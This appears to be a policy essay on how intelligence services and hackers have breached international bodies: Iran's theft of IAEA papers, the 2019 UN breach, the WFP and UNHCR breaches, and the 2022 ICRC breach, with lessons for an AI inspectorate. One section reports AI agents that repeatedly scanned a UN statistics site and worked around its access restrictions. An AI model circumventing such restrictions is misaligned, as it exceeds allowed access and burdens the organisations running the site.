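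This finding carries more weight than Bennett's release because the IAEA can compare a seized page with its own original. But the agency did not publish the documents, and it is not entirely clear which ones Grossi meant. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the documents included questions for upcoming inspections, which fits the Arak papers. They also note that the IAEA has the entire Iranian archive. Yet according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, Grossi told reporters on 9 June that the matter "dates to a few years ago", an odd description of papers from 2004. It seems more likely that he meant when the agency learned of the theft, but nothing public rules out that he was referring to a later theft.

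On 12 June the board declared that Iran was violating its nuclear obligations, in a resolution that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed. The resolution rested less on the stolen papers than on other failings in the report, chiefly Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material.

### From a list of questions to a cover story

Inspections work partly because the inspected state does not know how much the inspectors already know. An official who lies about a building risks contradicting a photograph in the inspectors' file, and that risk is much smaller if the state has read the file.

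Three days' notice of the 18 questions about Arak gave officials time to agree on their answers and brief everyone the inspectors were likely to meet. Inspectors can often detect a false account by asking several people the same question, but that works less well when everyone has rehearsed.

The evidence behind the questions is even more useful to an inspected state than the questions themselves. Satellite images in the file would have shown Iranian officials what the IAEA had seen from above, and gaps in the file would have suggested what it had missed. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told the Journal that Iran could then build its answers from information the agency already had and reveal nothing new. Such answers look cooperative because the details the inspectors check turn out to be true.

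Officials then need an innocent explanation that fits everything the inspectors know. *PM Bennett on Iranian FM's remarks in Davos* (Israeli Prime Minister's Office, 2022) quotes a handwritten note from Iran's then defence minister to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led the Amad Plan. The minister warned that "sooner or later" the agency would ask, and that Iran would need "a comprehensive cover story".

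The last step is to produce records that support the story, as Iran appears to have done for Gchine, a uranium mine and processing plant in the south of the country. Iran told the IAEA that the plant had always been civilian, and that a company called Kimia Maadan had been building it for the national atomic energy organisation until June 2003. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, studied a notice from the seized archive announcing the company's dissolution. The typed text dated the official announcement to 7 February 2002, but someone had written 8 June 2003 above it in blue ink, the same date Iran gave the IAEA. The later date helped make the plant look like a civilian project that had run for its full contract, rather than part of a military programme.

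Albright and Burkhard checked the two dates against other notices in an Iranian government database. The company's notice was number 32/40479. Number 32/40478 was dated 7 February 2002, whereas two notices from 8 June 2003 had numbers just above 9,100. Only the typed date fits this sequence. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on trusting Israel, although a careful forger could have looked up a plausible number in the same database. Albright and Burkhard had also not seen the version that Iran gave the IAEA.

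It is less certain that the stolen papers prompted this deception. Albright and Burkhard's earlier work found that Iranian leaders decided in 2003 to present Gchine as civilian, before the date of any IAEA paper that Iran is publicly known to have held. An official who asked for the altered date wrote that the agency would ask about the company and that "we must hurry". He might have learned this from a stolen document, or expected it because inspectors were already investigating Iran's nuclear programme. The stolen papers probably helped Iran refine its cover stories and decide which were urgent, but it would have needed cover stories anyway.

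A stolen file can also reveal where the inspectors got their information. The evidence in the Arak report came from satellites and open sources, so it exposed nobody. But if an inspector asked an AI company about a training run that only six employees knew about, the company would have six suspects, even without finding the informant's name in the file.

A state that has read the inspectors' file can prepare only for what the inspectors knew when they wrote it. A follow-up question that nobody wrote down, or a record the state forgot to alter, can still expose a false account.

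### How Iran got them

The 2004 memo states that Iranian intelligence obtained the papers "using intelligence methods". That could mean a recruited employee, a hacked computer, a copied briefcase or a cooperative diplomat from another country. Iran International's *Iran Obtained Secret IAEA Documents That Helped Hide Nuclear Information* (2022) reported suspicions of a major security breach but did not explain how it happened. Albright and colleagues found no explanation in the agency's 2025 report either.

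The incidents of 2011 and 2012 cannot explain how Iran obtained papers that it already had in 2004. Iranian officials could also have tampered with inspectors' devices in earlier years, but there is no public evidence that they did.

A human source is at least plausible, because confidential IAEA papers have often reached outsiders. In 2009 the Associated Press published excerpts from internal documents about Iran's suspected weapons work, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2009) then published more from what it understood to be a working paper. Agency staff were then arguing over how much of this material to make public, which could have given someone a reason to leak it. Someone who leaks to the press would not necessarily help Iran, but Iran needed only one person with access.

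The IAEA may know how it lost the papers but not have disclosed how. If it does not know, it cannot be sure that it has prevented more papers from being taken the same way.

### Iran's reply and its accusations

In its formal answer of 3 June 2025, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the accusation slander, said the agency had offered no proof, and demanded a retraction. Iran also objected that much of the wider report relied on material from Israel, which it accused of sabotaging its facilities and assassinating its scientists.

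The complaint about proof is reasonable coming from the public, who cannot examine the evidence. The objection to Israeli sources has less force here, because the IAEA can recognise its own documents without relying on Israel's word. That objection is serious when the question is what Iran did at a particular site twenty years ago.

A week later Iran made a similar accusation against the agency. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an Iranian intelligence source who said Iran had obtained a secret Israeli archive. The source claimed that the IAEA had given Israeli intelligence Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

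The files that Iranian media released on 12 June did not support the claim of collusion. The Jerusalem Post found that they contained public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, routine correspondence between him and the Israeli ambassador to the agency, and the ambassador's personal emails, which may have been hacked. The newspaper is Israeli and had a side in the dispute, but ordinary contact between Grossi and a member state's ambassador would not be evidence of collusion.

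Later in 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, announced another release, which included personal photographs of Grossi. This time he alleged that Israel had spied on the IAEA and its director general, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* noted that nobody could independently verify Iran's claims.

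Khatib's allegation weakens the charge of collusion, because if Israel was spying on the agency, it could have taken Iran's letters without anyone's help. But a government that finds its confidential letters in an enemy's files cannot easily tell whether the inspectors handed them over or had them stolen, and it may stop cooperating in either case.

The accusations continued after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the first site hit was a fuel plant whose location only the IAEA had known, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility*. That cannot be literally true, because the Iranians who built and ran the plant also knew where it was. Israel had shown in 2018 that it could obtain nuclear secrets in Tehran.

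Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that Eslami again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies. In the same month, Iran told the agency it would not discuss resuming monitoring while under threat of attack. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran as blaming the American president's public threats, so leaks are at most part of the reason for Iran's refusal.

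### What the secrecy rules cover

The IAEA's safeguards system, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may disclose these secrets, and any other confidential information they learn through safeguards, only to the director general and to colleagues whom the director general has authorised to know it for their work. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, also requires a "stringent regime" of protection. The regime must include conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches, and the board must approve and periodically review it.

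These rules are meant mainly to reassure the states and companies that let inspectors in. American companies, for instance, can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to treat a document as especially sensitive if they identify the relevant part and give their reasons. The regulator weighs the company's competitive position against the United States' promise to cooperate with the IAEA. AI companies would probably demand something similar for model weights and training methods.

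A secrecy duty can deter employees from talking and gives the agency grounds to punish those who do. It cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a laptop, and it does not bind the governments that receive the agency's reports. In 2015 Iran protested when the Associated Press obtained a confidential arrangement for inspecting its Parchin military site. In November 2026 reporters saw a confidential report on Iran on the day the IAEA sent it to member states. Two days later, in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an Iranian spokesman complained of repeated early leaks to Western media and called them intentional. The reports do leak, but any of the governments that receive them could be responsible.

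As a member of the IAEA, Iran already receives those reports. In the 2000s it stole internal papers from the agency, in which inspectors record what they suspect, what they can prove and what they will ask next. An AI inspectorate would keep a whistleblower's account among similar papers.

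## The undisclosed breach of UN offices in 2019 and the UN system's security budgets

The IAEA has never said publicly how Iran obtained the agency's papers. In the summer of 2019, intruders broke into the network of the UN's Geneva and Vienna offices, and technicians worked out within weeks how they had entered. But the UN did not tell the public, or most of the staff whose details the intruders could have taken. The breach became known in January 2020 only because someone leaked an internal report to The New Humanitarian, a news organization that had once been part of the UN's humanitarian office.

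### From Vienna to Geneva

The intruders entered in mid-July 2019 through a server at the UN's Vienna office. It ran SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents and running internal websites. They exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in February. Help Net Security's *UN hacked* points out that the UN's technicians should have installed the fix within a month. Five months after its release they still had not, and by then attackers were using the flaw against a wide variety of targets around the world. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who reviewed the leaked report, told the Associated Press that the intruders appeared to have entered through an anti-corruption tracker at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

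The intruders moved from Vienna through the UN's internal connections to its main office and its human rights office in Geneva. The human rights office investigates abuses by governments, some of which want to identify its sources. Its own precautions could not prevent UN staff in another country from leaving a server unpatched.

An alert sent to the UN's technical staff on 30 August read, "We are working under the assumption that the entire domain is compromised," according to Cybersecurity Help's *Leaked docs show dozens of United Nations servers hacked*. A domain is a group of accounts and computers under common administration. According to the alert, the intruders showed no sign of activity and were assumed to have established a position and be lying dormant. They had therefore been inside for about six weeks, which was long enough to copy a great deal, though much shorter than the six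 months or more that the makers of Duqu 2.0 spent inside Kaspersky.

Technicians in Geneva worked through at least two weekends to disconnect the local data centre from the internet, replace passwords and check that the systems were clean. They had to rebuild 20 machines. According to the internal report of 20 September, which later leaked, they were still assessing the damage. They had not identified the malware, the servers to which it sent stolen data, or how the intruders had kept their access. They had found a range of internet addresses in Romania that the intruders might have used, but attackers commonly operate through other people's machines, so the addresses are weak evidence of the intruders' location.

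### Counting the servers

News accounts of the breach give different but compatible numbers of servers. The New Humanitarian counted at least 40: 33 at the UN's Geneva office, three at the human rights office and at least four in Vienna. The Associated Press, working from the same report, gave 42 and added that technicians considered another 25 suspicious. It also mentioned two servers used by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which The New Humanitarian did not list separately. Those two would explain the difference if they were not among the 33 in Geneva. Alternatively, there may have been six servers in Vienna.

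What was on the servers matters more than how many there were. The intruders copied the active directory from all three offices. This is the database in which a Windows network records its users and what each of them may open. They also got into accounts, including those of domain administrators, who can control every other account in their part of the network. Enterprise Times' *United Nations server hack kept under wraps* (2020) adds that they could view all the data on the servers and learned details of the UN's antivirus software, which would help them avoid it next time.

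### What the human rights office denied

The UN Human Rights Office gave a much more reassuring account on the day the story broke. In its *Clarification of circumstances surrounding hacking of OHCHR* (2020), the office said that the hackers had reached only a self-contained part of its system, and that the development servers there, which programmers use to build and test software, held nothing sensitive. It confirmed that the hackers had obtained its user directory, which listed staff and devices, but said they had not obtained passwords or reached other parts of the system.

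This does not necessarily contradict the August alert, which set out a precaution for the whole network before anybody had investigated properly. The statement came five months later and concerned three servers. Technicians may well have established by then that those three held only test data.

The denial is hard to support because the intruders had cleared the logs, which record who opened which files and when. Without logs, an organization can say what it stored on a server but has trouble showing that an intruder did not reach beyond it. The denial is also hard to reconcile with the UN's explanation for its silence. The Washington Examiner's *UN suffered ‘serious’ hack of dozens of servers last year* reports that the UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said the Geneva and Vienna offices had decided against disclosure because "the exact nature and scope of the incident could not be determined".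 The human rights office might have understood its own few servers better than the other two offices understood theirs, but the UN as a whole could not rule out that the intruders had taken something important.

Dujarric's statements are hard to reconcile. He described the attack as serious and said it had compromised "core infrastructure components" in both cities. When a reporter asked why the UN had not disclosed it, he answered that the server in Geneva belonged to a development environment and contained test data, according to SC Magazine's *United Nations withheld news of systems hack in European offices*. That answer fits the human rights office's servers but not the roughly 39 other servers.

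An anonymous senior UN technology official estimated that the intruders had downloaded about 400 gigabytes. The internal report suggested that this might include emails, databases, commercial information and personal data. Nobody has published a better figure, but this one comes from a single official who was openly angry with the organization. The contents also can't be inferred from the volume, since 400 gigabytes could be millions of documents or a few copies of a large system.

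### Espionage without a suspect

The UN said it lacked the information to determine who was responsible. Dujarric thought the methods showed "a high level of resource, capability and determination". Another official told the Associated Press that the intruders had hidden their tracks so well that a state might have been behind the attack.

Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the leaked report, drew the opposite conclusion from the missing logs. He said the best intelligence services edit logs to remove their own activity, whereas a technician who sees an empty log knows something is wrong. How the attackers got in is not evidence of a state either, because the SharePoint flaw was public and many kinds of attacker were exploiting it.

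Williams nevertheless thought the operation was espionage. The intruders had targeted the user directories of three offices and infected relatively few machines, apparently choosing ones that served their purpose. This selectivity is better evidence of espionage than the general impression of sophistication, since a criminal looking for money would have less use for a human rights office's staff list. It suggests a motive but does not identify a government.

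Hank Thomas, a security executive quoted by SC Magazine, guessed that an autocratic government wanted to see what the UN was writing about it and learn who in its country was informing the UN. He had no evidence beyond the choice of target, but the possibility he described should have worried the UN most, whoever was behind the breach. Those it may have affected included staff of the UN's envoy for Syria and human rights officers who interviewed witnesses.

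### A password reset without a reason

About 4,000 people worked in the three offices. Only the internal technology teams and the heads of the Geneva and Vienna offices learned of the breach. iTnews' *UN offices in Geneva, Vienna targeted by 'well-resourced' cyber attack last year* reported that everyone else was told to change their password, but not why. "People who needed to be notified were notified," Dujarric told reporters.

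Changing a password keeps an intruder out of an account in future, but it does not protect the people mentioned in emails the intruder has already copied. A human rights officer who knew of the breach could have warned a witness, arranged a different way to communicate, or looked more carefully at messages that appeared to come from colleagues. An officer who thought the password reset was routine had no reason to take these precautions.

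An announcement on 30 August, when the UN believed the intruders were dormant, would have alerted them before technicians were ready to remove them. That could justify several weeks of silence, perhaps longer, since the UN did not agree on a full recovery plan, which involved rebuilding infrastructure and replacing keys and passwords, until December. But the UN gave a different reason, which was that it did not know what the intruders had taken. That uncertainty is a reason to warn more people, because nobody can be ruled out.

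Ian Richards, who led the UN's staff council, asked how far staff should trust the UN's systems and whether they should "start putting their information elsewhere." The UN had told officials in June 2019 not to use WhatsApp because it did not consider the service secure, but some staff said colleagues still used it regularly. A 2021 review of the UN system's defences by Flores Callejas and colleagues lists such unofficial tools, known as shadow IT, among the problems that deserve more attention. An organization's security team cannot patch or monitor a system it does not know about. If staff learn that a breach was concealed and move their work to their own phones, the next breach may therefore be harder to detect.

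The affected staff learned of the risk to their data from the press, after a whistleblower, a UN technology professional, leaked the documents. The senior official who estimated the size of the theft also complained of a "cover-up culture".

### Why no law forced disclosure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company in Vienna would normally have had 72 hours to report such a breach to a regulator, and would also have had to tell the people affected if the risk to them was high. The UN has immunity from national law, including data protection law, so no regulator could demand a report, inspect the servers or impose a fine. This immunity comes from the same body of treaty law that the UN invokes when governments tap its telephones.

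Enterprise Times rightly objects that the UN should not use diplomatic immunity to hide cyber attacks, but applying national law to the UN would be a poor remedy. A breach report describes where an organization's defences failed and what the intruders could reach. Requiring an organization to give one to its host state would therefore put sensitive information in the hands of a government that might be spying on it. Giving a regulator the power to inspect the organization's servers would be worse.

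Immunity does not prevent an organization from making its own rules or disclosing a breach voluntarily. WADA told Stepanova that someone had opened her account, and it announced the break-in although it could not say who was responsible. States that set up an AI inspectorate could use its founding agreement to require it to tell sources promptly when someone may have obtained their identity data, and to have an independent officer check any decision to delay. Otherwise, whether to tell sources would be up to managers whose reputations would suffer from disclosure, as it was in Geneva.

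### What the UN's inspectors found in 2021

Intruders were inside a UN network again between April and August 2021, according to CCDCOE's *UN data breach (2021)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. The UN confirmed that it had detected further attacks linked to that breach, and nobody publicly identified the intruders. In July 2021, the team that runs Umoja, the UN's administrative software, announced that it had moved the system to a Microsoft service that supports a second login check, a measure WADA had introduced three years earlier.

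The review by Flores Callejas and colleagues, published the same year, describes the position five years ago and relies mainly on the organizations' own accounts. All of them had experienced some form of attack. More than two thirds had seen threats and weaknesses increase sharply during the pandemic, when staff began working from home, beyond the reach of many central protections. The rush to remote work also led some organizations to start security projects they had been postponing.

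The inspectors found large differences between organizations. More than two thirds had written policies specifically on cybersecurity, but in four the whole function was "nascent at most". The inspectors were less confident that people who ignored the policies faced any consequences, and they heard that some departments saw security procedures as an obstacle to their work.

This may help explain why the SharePoint server was vulnerable. If Suiche was right that the intruders came in through an anti-corruption tracker, the weak point was a tool for a particular programme, the kind an office may set up for its own work and then neglect. The inspectors wanted departments outside IT to include security in the design of their projects, but doubted that all of them were willing. A central security team can order a fix to be installed within a month, but someone also has to know that the server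 exists and be responsible for it.

The inspectors also found that organizations offered many training courses but made no consistent effort to match them to the risks that different users posed. They singled out conference delegates, interns and visitors, who often connect their own devices to an organization's network and are unlikely to know its rules. An inspectorate would have many such users, including experts on short contracts and representatives of the states it inspects.

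### The trouble with security budgets

The inspectors had difficulty establishing how much UN organizations spent on cybersecurity, which they attributed to the way the organizations set their budgets and kept their accounts. Security spending can be spread among many items, such as software licences, staff salaries and outside contracts, so two organizations with the same protection may report very different amounts. The organizations said they had increased their spending, but their security specialists still considered shortages of money and staff an obstacle.

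A budget is a poor measure of protection, although more money would help an organization that has nobody to watch its network at night. The February 2019 fix for SharePoint needed someone to install it but no new equipment. An organization could buy expensive monitoring software and still leave the same server exposed. The inspectors therefore recommended that the head of each organization review its practices as a whole, including training, staffing and accountability, and report the results to the governing body.

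The UN system treated security as a technical matter, so its governing bodies had mostly not been involved. The inspectors thought these bodies should decide how much risk an organization may take and provide enough money to keep it at that level. That advice is sensible for most institutions, but an international organization's managers have to persuade member states to pay for better defences by describing what is wrong with the present ones, and those states may include the attackers.

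The inspectors recognised the danger and advised managers to tell governing bodies only as much as they needed to know, without weakening the organization's defences. They also left specific security arrangements out of their own report. They found that audit and oversight committees had already brought about practical improvements, including a new post of chief information security officer in at least one organization. An AI inspectorate could use such a committee, with a few independent experts who examine its weaknesses in detail and then tell the member states whether the budget is adequate, without revealing the specific weaknesses.

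Organizations could also buy protection together. The inspectors favoured shared services where they made sense, since UN bodies run joint programmes and depend on one another's work, but they accepted that an organization's defences have to suit its data and its adversaries. A shared service can provide expertise that a small agency could not afford alone. It also creates a single target, and the 2019 intruders had already used the connections between UN offices to move from one to another.

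### Four agencies since 2024

The breaches have continued. Greig (2026), in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*, lists a 2024 ransomware attack on the UN Development Programme and a 2025 breach of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Two larger breaches followed, and their victims were people who depended on UN aid. Nobody appears to have publicly blamed a state for any of these four incidents.

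The first of those was at the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency. ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026) reported that the intruders exposed names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and location data. More than two million people in Gaza had entered their details in the agency's online registration system. Greig dates WFP's announcement of an investigation to July 2026, but the breach was already public by early June.

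WFP said it was not aware of any misuse of the data. The digital rights group Access Now questioned whether WFP could know this, citing a report by The New Humanitarian that WFP had not done a risk assessment by 31 May. The criticism is sound, because an armed group or intelligence service that used a phone number to find someone would not tell WFP where it got the number. Access Now also objected that people in Gaza had no real choice about registering, because the alternative was to go without food. The same problem arises wherever an organization asks frightened people to trust it with their details, because they carry most of the risk of a breach and have no say in how the organization protects its servers.

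On 4 December 2026, UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, announced that an attack had exposed the personal information of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, all in Africa except Bangladesh. The intruders had exploited a flaw in a system that UNHCR uses to monitor refugees' health and nutrition. The data included names, email addresses, employment details and, for 140,000 people, health information. UNHCR did not know who was responsible and did not say when the attack had taken place. The food agency's breach probably affected more people, since its figure of 600,000 is a count of households.

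Some of those refugees may have fled governments that would like to find them. The records would also be valuable to criminals, so this does not mean that a government stole them. As in 2019, the agency doesn't know who has the data and has to plan for it reaching whoever could do the most harm with it. Unlike the UN offices breached in 2019, UNHCR made the breach public while the culprit was still unknown, set up a website for those affected and said it would inform and support them, although no national law could have compelled it to.

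UNHCR had also shrunk. It spent 3.83 billion dollars in 2025, 22 per cent less than in 2024, and by January 2026 it had cut 6,600 positions, more than a third of its workforce. These are agency-wide figures, and nothing public shows that the cuts reached the people who maintained the health system or that they contributed to the breach. But cuts this large worsen the problem the inspectors described, because some systems will probably lose the person who knew how they worked, while their records remain just as sensitive.

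### When the intruder is an AI agent

In 2026 UN technicians also had to deal with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the internet with little supervision. An independent researcher, Rowan H-J (2026), found in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* that agents had scanned a statistics site run by the UN's trade and development body about 16,500 times between 13 April and 19 June, an average of almost 250 scans a day. News reports, including Hale's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026), spread the finding more widely.

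The agents seem to have been looking for public information, such as figures on food trade. When the site refused some of their requests, they found ways around its restrictions and got better at extracting data over time. Rowan H-J does not report that they reached the UN's internal systems. According to the Chinese news report *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (澎湃新闻, 2026), Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford University, described the behaviour as close to hacking but essentially very aggressive data collection.

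The link to OpenAI is strong but not conclusive. Some of the agents' pages and requests had labels containing "ChatGPT" or "OAI", but anyone could have imitated these. Better evidence comes from a page listing the addresses used in the scans. The page was created from 54 internet addresses, 45 of which had also been used in earlier activity that OpenAI had confirmed was the work of its agents. Rowan H-J considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and had offered to brief the UN, and that most of the activity it had examined so far involved routine research tasks.

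This was not state espionage, but it makes espionage harder to recognise. Repeated probing of a website used to suggest that somebody was interested in the organization behind it, but now it may only mean that somebody asked an AI system a question, for example about trade in plastics. A government looking for weaknesses in the UN's websites could hide its probing among such requests, or use similar agents and let the UN blame a technology company.

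Agents may also remove the protection that small systems get from being uninteresting. Human hackers have limited time and usually spend it on something more valuable than trade statistics, but the agents made thousands of attempts to get them. If attackers can search for weaknesses at that scale, they are much more likely to notice a forgotten project website, and one neglected server in Vienna was enough for attackers to reach the human rights office in Geneva.

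On 23 September, three days before Rowan H-J published the findings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the Security Council. He called for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly discovered flaws and threats. International organizations would also need access to those channels and enough staff to act on the warnings, since the UN had five months' notice of the SharePoint flaw before the 2019 breach.

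## The 2022 breach of the Red Cross's records on missing people

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that hackers had broken into servers holding the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people. It announced the breach within a day, whereas the UN had kept quiet about the 2019 breach of its European offices. The ICRC later published an unusually frank account of how the hackers got in and what it had failed to do.

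### Records made for finding people

The servers supported Restoring Family Links, a programme that the ICRC runs with national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies to reconnect relatives separated by war, disaster or migration. Someone looking for a missing brother can file a tracing request or send a message through the Red Cross. The movement reunites an average of 12 missing people with their families every day, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). At least 60 national societies had contributed the stolen records. The societies need to share data because missing people and their families are often in different countries, but sharing it meant that one break-in exposed records from all of them.

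The files covered missing people and their relatives, detainees, and children separated from their parents. A government could use them to arrest its opponents, and traffickers could use them to find children who are alone, according to the ICRC's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Data* (2022), a paper written for a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. Even a record that does not show where a missing person is may name relatives whom a government could question or threaten.

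### Seventy days on the servers

The hackers entered on 9 November 2021, according to the ICRC (2022). They used a flaw in ADSelfService Plus, a Zoho product that lets employees reset their own passwords and reach several systems with one login (The Record, *Red Cross blames hack on Zoho vulnerability, suspects APT attack*). The FBI and two other American agencies had warned in September that advanced hacking groups were already exploiting the flaw (The Cyber Post). A fix was available, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of fixes a year, admitted that it had not installed this one in time.

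The flaw was especially dangerous because it was in a password system, which can give an intruder access to everyone's accounts. It allowed an intruder to plant a web shell, a small program that takes commands over the internet, and then to steal administrators' passwords and copy the network's directory of users. The ICRC does not say which of these things the hackers did, but it does say that they used their tools to pass as legitimate users or administrators. The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the system had to decrypt records for authorized staff, so it also decrypted them for hackers who appeared to be staff. An AI inspectorate that kept informants' names in an encrypted database would have the same weakness if an administrator's login could open it.

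The ICRC's anti-malware software blocked some of the hackers' files, but most of the files were built to get past it. The ICRC discovered the breach when it installed more advanced monitoring software on the servers, as part of an upgrade it had begun in February 2021. A security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly, and on 18 January 2022 the ICRC established that hackers had been inside the servers.

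The hackers therefore had access for 70 days before the ICRC detected them. The ICRC compares this with IBM's average of 212 days for detecting a breach. That is little comfort, because copying half a million people's contact details takes far less than 70 days, and the ICRC presumes that the hackers did copy them. According to an early version of its account, which the ICRC (2022) published in late January, the hackers also obtained the login details of about 2,000 staff and volunteers. They got no further because the ICRC kept these servers separate from the rest of its network.

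### How far the evidence points to a state

Massimo Marelli, the ICRC's head of data protection, said the attack was sophisticated enough to be the work of a state or a "state-like" group (Worley, 2022, *ICRC says cyberattack was 'state-like' in nature*). The hackers disguised their programs with a skill few people have and used tools that are not publicly available. The ICRC says such tools belong mainly to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which typically, but not always, work for states.

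The most distinctive evidence is code that the hackers wrote to run only on the ICRC's servers. Their tools referred to the servers' MAC address, a number that identifies a machine's network hardware. In an open letter a month after the discovery, the ICRC's director-general, Robert Mardini, wrote that he believed the purpose was to avoid detection and hinder a later investigation (Mardini, in *ICRC cyber-attack*). An investigator who copied such code to a laboratory computer might see it do nothing.

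The ICRC takes the code as proof that the attack was targeted, but the code shows only that the hackers wanted to stay on these particular servers, not that they had set out to attack the Red Cross. A MAC address is not normally visible from the internet, so the hackers probably learned the one in the code after they got in. They may have been trying the Zoho flaw on many organizations and found the tracing records by chance.

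As with the UN's SharePoint server, the method of entry does little to identify the attackers. The security newsletter Risky Business pointed out that by 9 November anyone could have found a program to exploit the flaw. It also ruled out the United States and its closest intelligence allies on the grounds that the breach harmed humanitarian work that all states had pledged to support, but that reasoning would rule out every other government too.

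The only public evidence linking the breach to a country is weak. On 19 January, the day the ICRC announced the breach, someone calling himself Sheriff offered the data for sale on a criminal forum and told Mardini to name a figure he could pay. The journalist Brian Krebs found that Sheriff had registered with an email address that the FBI had linked to an Iranian propaganda operation (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). Krebs's tip came from an anonymous person who had first offered him money from a ransomware attack, but a researcher or journalist separately confirmed that the address belonged to Sheriff's account. Sheriff may never have had the data, and could have tried to profit from the breach after reading the ICRC's announcement. His earlier posts sought access to organizations he could extort, which suggests that he was more likely a criminal than a spy. The ICRC said that it had received no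 ransom demand and had no conclusive evidence that anyone was trading the records.

The ICRC named no one, saying it could not establish who was responsible. Marelli suggested the ICRC would not publish a name even if it found one, because others could exploit the finding politically. The ICRC depends on governments and armed groups to let it cross front lines and visit prisoners, and the culprit might be one of them. An AI inspectorate would also need access to states that might have hacked it, but it could not stay as quiet as the ICRC, because its job would include accusing states of violations.

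### Half a million people to warn

The ICRC took the servers offline and announced the breach on 19 January. Mardini told the hackers, "Do not share, sell, leak or otherwise use this data." The ICRC also offered to speak to them in confidence. It had nothing to lose by appealing to them, and the appeal might have swayed someone who had not yet decided what to do with the files. By June the ICRC knew of no case in which anyone had published or traded the files, though, as with the food agency's data from Gaza, that does not rule out misuse.

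Warning the people in the records was much harder. The ICRC and the national societies used telephone calls, letters, hotlines and public announcements, and sent teams to remote communities to tell people in person. They assessed the risk to each person before deciding how to handle the case. A warning can itself do harm, for example if the wrong person reads a letter showing that someone has been in touch with the Red Cross. An inspectorate would have the same difficulty warning a whistleblower whose employer might be watching.

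The ICRC's *Cyber security incident* (2022) told the people affected to distrust messages sent in the Red Cross's name, and reminded them that the Red Cross never charges for its help. A swindler who had a family's tracing request would know which missing relative to name. People could also ask to withdraw their data.

Meanwhile, staff used spreadsheets to continue the search for missing people. *Safeguarding humanitarian organizations from digital threats* (Rodenhäuser, Staehelin and Marelli, 2022) reports that for several weeks they could offer only a minimal service, and at times went back to pen and paper. After outside specialists had tested the systems by trying to break in, the ICRC relaunched them with two-factor authentication and better threat detection. On 24 June, more than five months after the shutdown, the systems were online but not yet at full capacity.

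The ICRC also changed how it finds and fixes flaws in its software. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), which brings the national societies together, has developed standard agreements for sharing personal data with them in emergencies, according to a 2023 post by Rodenhäuser, Pelucchi and De France. Such agreements can reduce careless sharing, but they would not have stopped a hacker posing as an administrator. Worley reported that the breach revived the question of whether aid organizations should collect some of this data. A tracing service can reduce its data collection less than most aid organizations can, because it needs people's names to find them.

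### What openness cost

Announcing the breach quickly led to mistakes. The ICRC first said that the hackers had targeted a Swiss company that stored its data, and later had to explain that they had attacked the ICRC's own servers. On 28 January the French Red Cross's *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers* (2022) still said that the breach had been discovered at a service provider. The first announcement may also have given Sheriff his opportunity. The ICRC also admitted that it had missed a fix, and Mardini called sharing such information "not a comfortable exercise".

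The ICRC was more worried about losing people's trust. It reported that most of the people it had told about the breach wanted it to keep looking for their relatives. That is encouraging, but these people were already using the service and may have had no other way to search. The group also excludes anyone who heard about the breach and decided never to ask for help.

Despite these drawbacks, disclosing the breach let people who learned of it take precautions, which most UN staff could not do in 2019. A public announcement could also reach migrants whose contact details were out of date. Other organizations learned which flaw to look for in their own systems. Specialists in how charities use data praised the ICRC for disclosing the breach quickly and for the resources it put into informing people.

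When the ICRC disclosed the breach, it kept the design of its systems secret and refused to say who the affected people were or where they came from. An inspectorate could similarly announce a breach without revealing which companies its informants worked for. The ICRC was probably right to disclose the breach, because it had to tell so many people that the news would almost certainly have leaked anyway, as happened at the UN.

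### Asking states to leave the data alone

Marelli argued that security spending has limits and that only a shared understanding that such data must not be targeted can prevent these breaches. He overstated this, since installing one available patch would have blocked these hackers' way in. But a determined state might have found another, and the ICRC has since tried to get governments to agree on clearer rules.

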